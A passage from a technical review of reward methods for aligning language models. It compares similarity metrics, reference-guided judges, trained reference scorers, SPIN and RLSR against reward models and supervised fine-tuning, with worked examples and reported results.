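| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The last row has two figures because Chang and colleagues give 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% in their analysis. With either figure, BLEU comes close to the reward models. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

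The length rule is a better baseline than a coin toss, since choosing the longer answer agrees with users 65% of the time and needs no references. BLEU with five references adds nine points to that, and the reward models add 10 to 13. BLEU therefore achieves most of the reward models' improvement over the length rule.

Disagreement among users may also shrink the differences between scorers. Each pair has one vote, and another user might have voted the other way. If Chatbot Arena users disagree as often as OpenAI's labelers did, even a perfect model of the average user would score well below 100%, and a good scorer would look only slightly better than a mediocre one.

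BLEU can use several references. An n-gram counts as a match if it appears in any of them, so a valid paraphrase has more chances to match. If a second teacher had written "Wait until the soil feels dry, then water," the correct basil reply would share 7 words, 5 word pairs, 3 three-word sequences and 1 four-word sequence with the references, and its BLEU score would rise from 0 to 0.43. The wrong reply would stay at 0.43, so the two replies would tie instead of being ranked in the wrong order.

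Agreement with human choices rose as Chang and colleagues added references, but they also changed the mix of teachers. They started with Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, then added o4-mini, Claude and finally Qwen-Max. Gemini was one of the less useful teachers on its own and Claude one of the best, so part of the rise may come from which models wrote the later references. Using all five references improves agreement by at most about two points over a single reference from Claude or GPT-4o.

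The choice of teacher mattered much more. References written by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave a worse result than the length rule. When a reference has the wrong facts or the wrong format, answers that share its mistakes score higher.

Length seems to have been the problem with Gemini's references, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the teachers, the correlation between this length gap and agreement was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that the useful matches get lost. The brevity penalty may be another reason. If one answer has 100 words and another has 120, the penalty alone gives the longer answer a 1.3-fold advantage against a 160-word reference. Against a 450-word reference, the advantage is 2.1-fold, and BLEU starts to behave like the length rule. Both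 parts of the formula are still necessary, because neither n-gram precision nor the brevity penalty agreed well with users when Chang and colleagues tried them separately.

They also ran a larger test to compare kinds of task, using 18,219 conversations with one Claude-written reference each. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Correct solutions can be written very differently, as with 2(x + 2) and 2x + 4, which are equal but share few n-grams. Checking against a reference works better in mathematics than in any other area if the checker can recognize equivalent answers, so the poor result comes from BLEU and not from the use of reference answers.

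The good result on writing is more surprising, because writing prompts have so many valid answers. One of Chang and colleagues' examples may help explain it. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shared the two language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference. Matching n-grams can therefore reflect whether an answer has the requested format and the right facts, even if its sentences are different, but they provide much less information about whether a poem is good.

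ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did, so BERTScore's use of vectors brought no clear benefit here. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, worked better than either alone, evidently because the two scores make different mistakes. This gives developers who already have a reward model a reason to supplement it with a reference answer rather than replace it.

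### BERTScore against a reward model

In Anthropic's preference data, the preferred and rejected answers are usually very different. Their average BERTScore F1 over about 112,000 pairs was 0.054, on a scale where two random sentences score about 0. Zhao and colleagues reasoned from this that resemblance to the preferred answer might indicate quality. But two good answers to an open question can also be very different, so the low average doesn't show that dissimilar answers are worse.

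The researchers tested the idea with 600 prompts, 200 each from a general instruction dataset, Anthropic's dialogues and a summarization dataset. A chat model with 7 billion parameters wrote three answers to each prompt, and the researchers added a fourth that was meant to be bad. For the dialogues and summaries, this was an answer that human labelers had rejected, and for the general instructions it was the word "none". The researchers used BERTScore recall to select the answer closest to the reference, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to select one without the reference. GPT-4o then compared the two selections, shown in both orders.

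| Metric | Model that wrote the answers | Metric wins | Tie | Reward model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | Zephyr-7B | 13.8% | 49.9% | 36.3% |
| METEOR | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.5% | 49.2% | 35.3% |
| BERTScore | Zephyr-7B | 23.8% | 49.0% | 27.2% |
| BERTScore | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.2% | 53.5% | 26.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report that BERTScore won or tied in about 70% of cases. The reward model won or tied in 76% to 80%. Excluding ties, BERTScore won 47% of contests with Zephyr's answers and 43% with Mistral's, and METEOR won about 30%. So BERTScore came close to the reward model but probably did slightly worse.

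Most of the 70% is ties, which have little to do with BERTScore's merits. A contest counted as a tie if both scorers chose the same answer, or if GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The planted answer, "none", makes identical choices more likely because any sensible scorer will avoid it. If the reward model avoids it, a scorer that also rejects it and picks one of the other three answers at random will match the reward model's choice a third of the time. If the random scorer then wins only 40% of the remaining contests, it "wins or ties" in 60% of cases, even before counting the ties caused by GPT-4o's inconsistent verdicts.

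The result also depends on the network that supplies BERTScore's vectors. Zhao and colleagues tried five networks on both Mistral's and Zephyr's answers, and the reward model won more often in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was BART with Mistral's answers, where BERTScore led by 22.0% to 21.5%. With BART and Zephyr's answers, BERTScore trailed by 16.5% to 36.2%.

This test measures human choice less directly than the Chatbot Arena study, because GPT-4o made the final decision and may share some biases with the models that wrote the answers and references. Still, it shows that a fairly small network with a good reference can choose nearly as well as a reward model of modest quality, though not that it could replace a strong reward model.

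### Judges that read the reference answer

A language model given the reference should be able to recognize a paraphrase and notice that "wet" contradicts "dry". Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for such judges. With RefEval, the judge decides which of two answers follows the instruction better. The prompt presents the reference as an effective and correct example, and the judge should use it to check facts and mark down material that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge decides only which answer is more similar to the reference. The judge should first identify which features of the reference matter for the instruction, and should ignore shared words in an answer that fails to do what the user asked.

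They tested both prompts on 1,385 pairs that people had already judged, from five datasets. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker models judged each pair in both orders.

| Prompt | What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | No reference | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference | No reference | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference but little guidance | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
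| Best prompt without an outside reference | The judge's own answer and list of criteria | 74.6% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's answer | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

RefEval is 6.8 points more accurate than the plain baseline, but 1.4 of those points come from better prompt wording unrelated to references. The fairest estimate of the reference's contribution is the 5.4-point difference between RefEval and the same researchers' reference-free prompt. Guidance on how to use the reference also mattered. Adding a reference to two earlier prompts that gave little such guidance raised accuracy by only about two points.

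Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 47.0% with the plain prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, and Llama-3-8B's from 60.1% to 77.5%. But much of the gain came from the prompt's wording, since these two judges reached 61.2% and 72.3% with the better prompt and no reference. Llama-3.1-70B was already at 85.2% and rose only to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B was slightly more accurate without a reference (83.3%) than with one (82.4%).

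The gain also depended on the kind of task. It was largest, from 61.7% to 74.9%, on a dataset in which the worse answer has an attractive tone or format but doesn't follow the instruction. On pairs from MT-Bench, which are closer to ordinary conversation, RefEval reached 76.7% and the best prompt without a reference reached 76.5%. The other datasets contained few contested judgements. Shi and colleagues left out the brainstorming and open question-answering parts of one because they were more subjective, and from another they used only pairs on which all annotators agreed. These choices make the human labels more reliable, but the average may overstate how much a reference helps when reasonable people disagree.

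GPT-4o gained little as a judge from references it had written itself. Its accuracy was 86.9% with the plain prompt, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. Asking for the closest match, as RefMatch does, helps judges that can't evaluate the answers well by themselves, but it may interfere with the judgment of stronger ones.

A developer who can use GPT-4o to write reference answers can also use it to label the pairs. For a developer choosing between the two, GPT-4o's 86.9% accuracy without a reference therefore matters more than the 79.1% that the 11 weaker judges averaged with one. The best of those judges came within about a point of GPT-4o. Reference answers are more attractive when the developer already has them, or when the pairs keep changing during training and sending each new batch to GPT-4o would be inconvenient.

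Many reinforcement learning algorithms need a score for each answer instead of a choice between two. When the 11 judges rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5, giving them a reference answer raised their accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. The gain is similar, but the resulting accuracy is more than five points below RefEval's on direct comparisons. GRPO would have to rely on this less accurate form of judgement unless the developer also ran comparisons within each group.

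### How good the reference has to be

Even a poor reference can help a weak judge. On four of the datasets, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.0% with no reference, 73.1% with one by Tulu-2-7B and 73.5% with one by GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2%, 83.4% and 85.6% in the same three conditions, so Tulu-2-7B's references barely helped the stronger judge. Taking a majority vote over five references from different frontier models improved accuracy by less than a percentage point over a single reference.

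Another question is whether people should write the references. The subtitle of *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues (2025), refers to the limitations of language-model judges "without human grounding". To explore this question, Shi and colleagues had an expert correct GPT-4o's references for 23 cases in which GPT-4o had judged wrongly using its own reference. The cases came from the dataset with deceptively attractive answers. The expert saw only the instruction and the reference, not the two answers or the human label.

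With the corrected references, GPT-4o's accuracy on the dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more pairs out of 319. It had been wrong on all 23 cases, so its score on them could only go up. The gains of almost two points each for GPT-4.1, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are therefore more convincing. These results suggest that human correction is worthwhile where the teacher tends to fail. The experiment did not test answers that people write from scratch, which might be better or worse than GPT-4o's.

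*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with different answers and asked judges to grade against the replacements. The judges often failed to do so when a replacement conflicted with the answer they would have given themselves. This tendency could protect training from an occasional wrong reference. But it would also lead a judge to ignore a correct reference when its own answer is wrong, which is when the reference would be most useful. The experiment covered only question answering, so the result may not carry over to advice or conversation.

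Agreement can be far higher when a question has one right answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small network that decides whether an answer matches a reference, trained on labels from a larger model. Eleven people checked a sample of those labels in 3,212 annotations and agreed with 97.5% of them. This figure measures agreement with the training labels, not with the small network's own decisions. It is about 18 points higher than RefEval's accuracy on preferences, probably because people agree much more easily on whether an answer is correct than on which of two acceptable answers is better.

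### Training a scorer to make the comparison

A developer can train a network specifically to score answers against a reference, rather than prompting a general model to do it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such network, called POLAR. It first learns to tell whether two answers come from the same policy, a task that needs no human labels.

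The researchers collected answers from many language models. For a given prompt, they took two answers from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another model, B₁. The network r reads the prompt and two answers and outputs a number, and its training loss is

−log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) ).

POLAR uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but instead of learning that one answer is better than another, as a reward model usually does, it learns that A₂ matches A₁ better than B₁ does. Suppose one model answers the basil prompt with a short instruction and another with a cautious list of possible causes. The network has to pick up on such habits to tell which answers came from the same model. If the reference answer later comes from a good model, a candidate that seems to come from the same model should get a high score.

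Same-policy training alone could make the network rely on a model's favorite opening phrase or its bullet points. A second stage addresses this with human judgements. One model writes three answers to a prompt, and people rank them A, B and C from best to worst. Treating A as the reference, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, A, B) − r(x, A, C) ).

All three answers come from the same model, so the network can rely less on that model's habits to tell B from C and has to learn why people ranked B higher. POLAR can do most of its training on data that people haven't ranked, but it still depends on human rankings for the rest, and it needs a reference answer every time it scores.

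Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on a benchmark of 3,162 questions with ranked answers. They gave it the top-ranked answer as the reference and checked whether it scored the second-ranked answer above the third. The version with 7 billion parameters was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Those were POLAR's strongest results, and its lead over a reward model with 72 billion parameters averaged 5.8 points across all tasks.

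The creative writing result is encouraging, since a single reference should be least useful there. But the reference given to POLAR was the answer the benchmark ranked highest, so it already contained information about what the ranking rewards. A teacher's answer in a real training set may not be as good. The researchers also tested the conventional reward models with and without the reference and reported the better result, but those models had not been trained to use one.

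PrefBERT is much smaller, with 150 million parameters. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, another answer and a quality rating s from 1 to 5. They rescaled the rating to (s − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75. The network turns the two answers into a vector h and predicts the rescaled rating as σ(w·h + b). Training minimizes the squared error of this prediction.

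*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example of what the ratings add. A user asked for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One model explained in 688 words that the request was a misunderstanding, and a person rated its answer 1. Another model wrote a 58-word appeal, which got a 4.

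| Scorer | 688-word answer, rating 1 | 58-word answer, rating 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

BERTScore and the reward model rank the two answers in the wrong order, and ROUGE-L barely separates them. PrefBERT ranks them correctly by a wide margin, even though its input omits the prompt, which contains the 66-word limit. It has to infer the right length from the reference. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it provides little evidence of how often PrefBERT is right.

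Li and colleagues say that metrics like ROUGE and BERTScore correlate poorly with human preferences, while Chang and colleagues found them nearly as good as reward models. Yapei Chang co-wrote both papers, which appeared within about a month of each other. The references may explain some of the difference, because a metric that measures closeness to a reference will do badly if the reference isn't what people want. Chang and colleagues got their best agreement with references written by strong, recent models. The references for Li and colleagues' training prompts were Reddit posts, web documents and answers by an early OpenAI model.

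### Why agreement may not survive training

Most of these studies compare answers that differ more than a policy's own attempts do. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and one model may be clearly better. In GRPO, the reward has to rank several answers by the same policy to the same prompt. Meta's reward model was far less accurate when two answers were close in quality than when one was clearly better, and a similarity metric may be too. An agreement rate of 74% on pairs from different models could therefore overstate how well BLEU ranks answers from one policy.

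The evidence that agreement predicts training results is weak. Chang and colleagues trained a model on references from each of five teachers and found a correlation of 0.34 between the results and each teacher's agreement rate. They call this moderately strong, but with only five teachers it could easily be chance. Dou and colleagues found a clearer mismatch when they trained versions of POLAR without the same-policy stage. These versions predicted preferences about as well as the full ones but produced worse policies when used as rewards. The full 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions also had similar accuracy, but the larger one was the better reward.

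Training also changes which answers the score has to rank. Suppose the original policy writes the correct basil paraphrase 100 times as often as the "stay wet" reply. An agreement study would rarely include the wrong reply, so scoring it too highly would lower BLEU's agreement rate by only about one percentage point. But the best policy under the penalized objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). With β at 0.1 and unsmoothed BLEU as the reward, the wrong reply becomes about 75 times more likely relative to the paraphrase, so the trained policy would write about three wrong replies for every four correct ones.

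## Imitating an answer or being rewarded for resembling it: theory and matched tests

A developer who has a good answer to every prompt could use those answers for SFT. Training with a similarity reward takes more compute, so it is only worthwhile if it produces a better model than SFT on the same answers.

One argument for the extra work of reward-based training is that the policy practices continuing its own text. During SFT, it always continues text from the reference answer. When a real user asks about basil, it has to continue its own text, and an opening such as "Is the pot waterlogged?" may never have come up in training. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, expect reward-based training to reduce this mismatch. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, are less sure. Practice usually helps a learner find out how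 to recover from its mistakes, but a language model can't take back tokens it has already written.

### All the good answers, or the most typical one

SFT and a similarity reward also train a model toward different policies. Suppose many people ask about yellowing basil in slightly different words, and each prompt comes with one reference answer. 40% of the references advise less water (A), 30% more light (B), and 30% more light and some fertilizer (C). A prompt's wording doesn't predict which advice its reference gives. The similarity is 0.8 between B and C, 0.2 between A and either of them, and 1 between any answer and itself.

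SFT reaches its lowest loss when the policy gives the three answers in the same proportions. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) take this general property as their starting point in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. If each answer counts as a single unit, the lowest average loss is 1.089. A policy that gave A half the time and the others a quarter each would have a loss of 1.109, and a policy that never gave A would have an infinite loss.

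A similarity reward leads somewhere else:

| Answer the policy gives | Reward if the reference is A (40%) | If it is B (30%) | If it is C (30%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The policy with the highest average reward gives only B or C, although A is the most common reference. B and C earn more on average because each also gets most of the reward when the other is the reference.

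The penalty for drift weakens this effect. If training starts from an SFT model that gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, and β is 0.1, the best policy gives A about 20% of the time and B and C about 40% each. As β approaches zero, the best policy almost never gives A.

The policy can also write answers that are not among the references. If the similarities are cosines between text vectors, the answer with the highest expected reward has a vector pointing in the same direction as the weighted average of the three reference vectors. Its similarity would be 0.68 with A and 0.81 with B and C, for an expected reward of 0.76. For the basil prompt, this might be a reply that mentions water, light and fertilizer, which could be more useful than any of the references. On other prompts, a compromise could be worse than any of the references, as a story halfway between a farce and a ghost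 story might be.

If the writers disagreed for a good reason, losing A means that users with overwatered plants get the wrong advice every time. But suppose 10% of the references are careless, each in its own way. Answers like these earn little similarity reward because they resemble few other references, while a model trained with SFT learns to write careless answers about 10% of the time. Meta's team reported this problem when it trained on its annotators' answers. If the careless answers all follow one template, though, each raises the reward for the others, just as B and C do.

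A calculation by Li and colleagues shows another possible advantage of a reward. A model starts by giving three answers with equal probability, and only one of them appears in the training data. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. A reward with an upper limit, combined with a drift penalty, leaves some probability on the other two. If the reward is 1 for the answer in the data and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5, the probabilities become 79%, 11% and 11%. Most datasets have one reference per prompt, so this could preserve good replies that nobody wrote down, though it would also preserve bad ones.

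### What the rejected answer adds

Suppose the reference is "Let the soil dry out before you water again." One reply leaves out "again", and another changes "dry out" to "stay wet". The reference alone doesn't show that only the second change is serious, but a preference pair in which a person rejects "stay wet" does. Pairs can also show where acceptable answers end. If labelers accept advice to fertilize monthly and reject advice to fertilize daily, the limit lies somewhere in between. A collection of good answers contains examples from only one side of that limit.

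A similarity metric fills this gap with its own ranking of errors, which can put "stay wet" above a correct paraphrase.

In 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reported an early test of how much the rejected answers help. Anthropic's researchers used datasets of better and worse answers to train models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained imitation models on only the better answers, and preference models to score the better answer above the worse one. They then tested how well each model picked out the better answers to new prompts. The imitation models chose the answer with the higher average log probability per token.

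The preference models did far better when quality was a matter of degree, as in 64,000 training pairs of summaries that people had ranked, and their lead often grew with model size. When answers were either right or wrong, such as Python functions that passed or failed their tests, preference and imitation models did about equally well. The researchers found this fairly intuitive, because with graded data a developer who uses imitation must either keep only the best answers, which leaves less data, or train the model to copy mediocre ones.

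Advice and conversation are more like summaries than like software tests, so the result favors preference pairs for most alignment data. However, the researchers measured how well models recognized good answers, not how well they wrote them. A similarity reward also gives the policy some information about worse answers, which the imitation models never had. In a footnote, the researchers suggest comparing the expert's answers with the model's own to get a contrast when the data contains no bad answers.

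### The policy's own answers as the worse ones

Chen and colleagues built a training method on this comparison and called it SPIN, short for Self-Play Fine-Tuning. The policy from the previous round, π_t, writes an answer y′ to each prompt in the SFT data. The new policy π then learns to prefer the reference answer y* to y′, with the loss

L_SPIN = −log σ( λ log[π(y*|x)/π_t(y*|x)] − λ log[π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)] ).

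This is the DPO loss with the reference answer as the preferred answer, the policy's own answer as the rejected answer, and the previous policy as the reference model. The constant λ takes the place of β. After each round, the updated policy generates new answers and training repeats.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. In the reference answer, the assistant says it has no current data and then names buses. The SFT model invented precise figures, including 55% for cars. After one round of SPIN, the model described the options without giving percentages. Nobody had labeled the figures as an error, but they were one way the policy's answers differed from the references.

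Training stops when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the references. Every answer is then as likely to appear as the winner as it is to appear as the loser, so the pushes cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only stopping point, provided that the model can represent the distribution and λ has a suitable value. In the ideal case each round gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [p*(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^(1/λ),

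where p* is the distribution of reference answers. Suppose the policy gives the basil answers A, B and C 70%, 15% and 15% of the time. With λ = 2, one round changes this to about 56%, 22% and 22%. With λ = 1, the policy would reach 40%, 30% and 30% at once.

SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT, and it keeps A, unlike the similarity reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits how good the model can become. If SPIN beats SFT, the reason must be how training approaches the target.

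Even that difference can vanish. Swamy and colleagues consider a version of SPIN that uses a linear loss and takes its samples from the current policy. The losing answers then contribute the average of ∇ log π(y′|x) over everything the policy might write. This average is always zero:

Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the policy gives it has no net effect, so the expected update is exactly the SFT update. SPIN differs from this simple version by using a logistic loss, which pushes less on pairs that the policy already separates well, and by taking its samples from an older policy. Any gain over SFT has to come from these differences.

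Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already been through SFT on about 200,000 dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, and they reused 50,000 of the prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More passes of SFT over the original data added less than 1%.

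After one round, SPIN's average on the six tests was similar to that of a DPO model trained from the same checkpoint on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. After two rounds, SPIN's average was higher. This is good evidence that reference answers can compete with model-made preference labels on those tests, but most of them measure knowledge or mathematics rather than helpfulness. The experiment did not include human labels.

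### Learning a reward from good answers alone

SPIN never produces a separate reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning does, by starting from good behavior and looking for a reward under which that behavior would be the best choice. Li and colleagues search for a reward r whose best policy, after the drift penalty, is as likely as possible to write the reference answers. They show that this is equivalent to solving

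max over r, min over π: average of [r(x, y*) − r(x, y′)]/β + KL(π‖π_ref),

where π writes y′ and KL(π‖π_ref) measures the policy's drift from the reference model. Training alternates between two steps. The reward model learns to score reference answers above the policy's answers, and the policy then learns to earn more of the new reward. The reward step resembles ordinary reward-model training, except that no one has to label a pair.

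This kind of reward can rank answers quite differently from a similarity metric. Dou and colleagues derive the reward from a target policy, using the same formula as DPO. If the starting policy gave the three basil answers equally often and β were 0.1, the reward that reproduces the 40%, 30%, 30% mix would be 0.018 for A and −0.011 for B and C. The similarity reward instead ranks B and C above A.

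Li and colleagues trained models on only the preferred answers in Anthropic's preference data, then compared the probabilities the models gave to both answers in held-out pairs. The SFT model gave the rejected answers higher probability than the preferred ones, while the models trained with inverse reinforcement learning did the reverse. Contrasting reference answers with the policy's own answers can thus recover some of the information in the rejected answers left out of training.

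Evidence that the models also wrote better answers is weaker. A public reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness scored a policy with 1.4 billion parameters higher than an SFT model. But the researchers had used the same reward model to select the 10,000 training answers, so the evaluation was not independent, and the method still depended on preference data.

They also tested a version without a separate reward model, which includes SPIN as a special case. On the same six tests that Chen and colleagues used, the small policy averaged 37.27 both before and after SFT, and at best 37.69 with the new method. The Zephyr model rose from 59.48 to 61.03, compared with 61.02 after two rounds of SPIN. Sampling more often than SPIN therefore made almost no difference to the best score. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) also describes learning a reward and a policy together, and reports improvements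 over SFT on the same kind of data.

A reward model trained this way may learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of how good it is. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), the reference answers came from GPT-4, while the policy for the harmlessness task was GPT-2, a far weaker model, so fluency alone would often tell their answers apart. One alternative in the paper trains the reward model to separate the original policy's answers from those of its fine-tuned version. Because these two models are closely related, there are fewer easy clues.

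The reward model also has to be updated as the policy changes. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a discriminator as the reward model, training it to tell the teacher's answers from the policy's. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the discriminator on answers from earlier versions of the policy as well as the latest ones. BLEU and other fixed metrics cannot adapt in this way when a policy exploits a weakness in them.

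### When judging is easier than writing

Preference training raises a similar puzzle, because a reward model can't contain more information about human choices than the pairs it learned from, and the policy's new answers add no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the pairs. The main condition is that reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences.

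In practice the longer route worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions so that the algorithm could not explain the difference. The offline policy trained on the original preference pairs. The online policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and trained on the best and worst of them, as picked by a reward model trained on the same original pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so extra prompts did not explain the gain.

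The researchers favor the explanation that judging can be simpler than writing. A judge may need only a few rules, such as whether the summary covers the main point and avoids inventing facts, while a writer must choose well at every token. A network can learn the simple judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies. As evidence, the researchers found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

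If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. With summaries of only two words, online training added about one point at most. It added nothing in another test, where the researchers used ROUGE-L both to label the pairs and to evaluate the results. The score still had room to rise, since another pass of offline training improved it slightly. To predict ROUGE-L from only a post and a summary, a network would have to encode the text of each reference summary, and a network that encoded the text could also generate it.

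The ROUGE-L result gives reason for caution about similarity rewards, but it does not test them directly. A reward model had to predict the ROUGE-L labels without seeing the reference summaries, whereas a similarity reward compares each new answer with its reference. The experiment also compared two ways of training on pairs, neither of which was SFT, so training directly on ROUGE-L might still have beaten imitation.

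The result does weaken the claim that similarity rewards work because judging is easy. Computing BLEU is easy only because the metric already has the reference answer. Users' new prompts have no reference, so the policy must have learned something that carries over to them. A reward can teach simple qualities, such as following the requested format, if answers close to the references tend to share them. But if closeness depends on the particular facts and words in each reference, there is no simple rule to learn, and SFT helps more directly by supplying every token. The argument fits a reference-guided judge better, since it is instructed to identify which features of the reference matter.

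### RLSR: the same answers used both ways

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) compared SFT with a similarity reward on the same prompts and reference answers. The experiments used 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, Tulu and Infinity, and three base models that had not yet been aligned. The policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was the cosine similarity between the embedding of its full text and that of the reference answer.

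The researchers tried two embedding networks, which produce these vectors. The small one has 33 million parameters and reads only the first 512 tokens of an answer. The large one has 8 billion parameters and can read the whole answer. The researchers also set a penalty of −1 for answers that repeated a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference. The drift penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. In the three-answer example, a coefficient that low would barely protect A if training ran to its optimum.

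The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The last two columns show results after Wang and colleagues applied RLSR to a model already trained with SFT.

| Data and base model | SFT | RLSR, small embedder | RLSR, large embedder | SFT then RLSR, small | SFT then RLSR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Llama-8B | 4.08% | 8.61% | 7.22% | 10.82% | 10.56% |
| Tulu, Qwen-7B | 8.28% | 16.43% | 14.23% | 15.72% | 17.49% |
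| Tulu, Qwen-32B | 14.09% | 19.11% | 20.13% | 19.43% | 20.51% |
| Infinity, Llama-8B | 14.92% | 11.17% | 10.83% | 24.70% | 30.51% |
| Infinity, Qwen-7B | 21.01% | 26.34% | 30.36% | 30.73% | 31.85% |
| Infinity, Qwen-32B | 37.10% | 35.94% | 42.21% | 45.28% | 46.53% |

In the headline result, which used the small embedder, Qwen-7B on Infinity scored 21.01% with SFT, 26.34% with RLSR and 30.73% with the two in sequence. With 805 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about three points, not counting differences between training runs. RLSR alone beat SFT in nine of the 12 comparisons, and the two in sequence beat SFT in all of them. SFT beat RLSR alone for Llama-8B on Infinity with either embedder, and narrowly for Qwen-32B on Infinity with the small one.

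Length correction affects some of these wins. On Tulu, Qwen-32B's RLSR answers were about a quarter shorter than its SFT answers and had a slightly lower uncorrected win rate (10.33% with the small embedder, against 10.85% for SFT), so RLSR's lead after correction did not come from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, RLSR scored higher than SFT with every model and dataset, but no score was above 7%, so those differences are less informative.

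SFT had its clearest win on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Llama-8B scored 17.99% before fine-tuning. SFT on Tulu raised this to 58.39%, while RLSR raised it only to 20.62% with the small embedder and lowered it to 13.67% with the large one. On Infinity, SFT reached 46.16% and RLSR stayed below 18%. An answer's embedding probably changes little when the answer runs ten words over the limit. Reinforcement learning also has to build on what the policy already writes, whereas SFT can show it a format it rarely uses. The Qwen models started out better at following such instructions, and with them RLSR lost to SFT on Tulu but won on Infinity.

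IFEval was one of 18 further tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and coding. With the small embedder, RLSR beat SFT in 78 of the 108 comparisons across models and datasets. Results differed on the two coding tests, with SFT winning five of six comparisons on HumanEval and RLSR winning all six on MBPP.

RLSR won many comparisons because it harmed the model less than SFT did. SFT on Tulu lowered Llama-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.40% to 57.01%, while RLSR left it at 65.03%. SFT on Tulu also left Qwen-7B slightly below its untrained AlpacaEval score of 8.98%. A reward that changes the model gently may be useful for this reason alone, but these losses also suggest that SFT could have been tuned better, which might have narrowed the gap. Wang and colleagues adjusted RLSR's learning rate for each model family but used one SFT rate for all three models. They also ran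 the two methods in different software, because the SFT module in their reinforcement learning package was unstable and produced repetitive answers.

The two-stage results have a different weakness, which is that those models had more training than the SFT models, and the researchers did not test a second round of SFT on the same data. Chen and colleagues found that extra SFT added little to their Zephyr model, so more training alone is unlikely to explain gains as large as Llama-8B's on Infinity, from 14.92% to 30.51%.

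Wang and colleagues also did not train the same base models with a reward model based on human or AI preference labels, which they list among the study's limitations. RLSR's 26.34% is higher than SFT's score with the same reference answers, but nobody knows what Qwen-7B would have scored if such a reward model had rated its eight answers to each prompt.

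## RefAlign: training on BERTScore, set beside published preference-training scores

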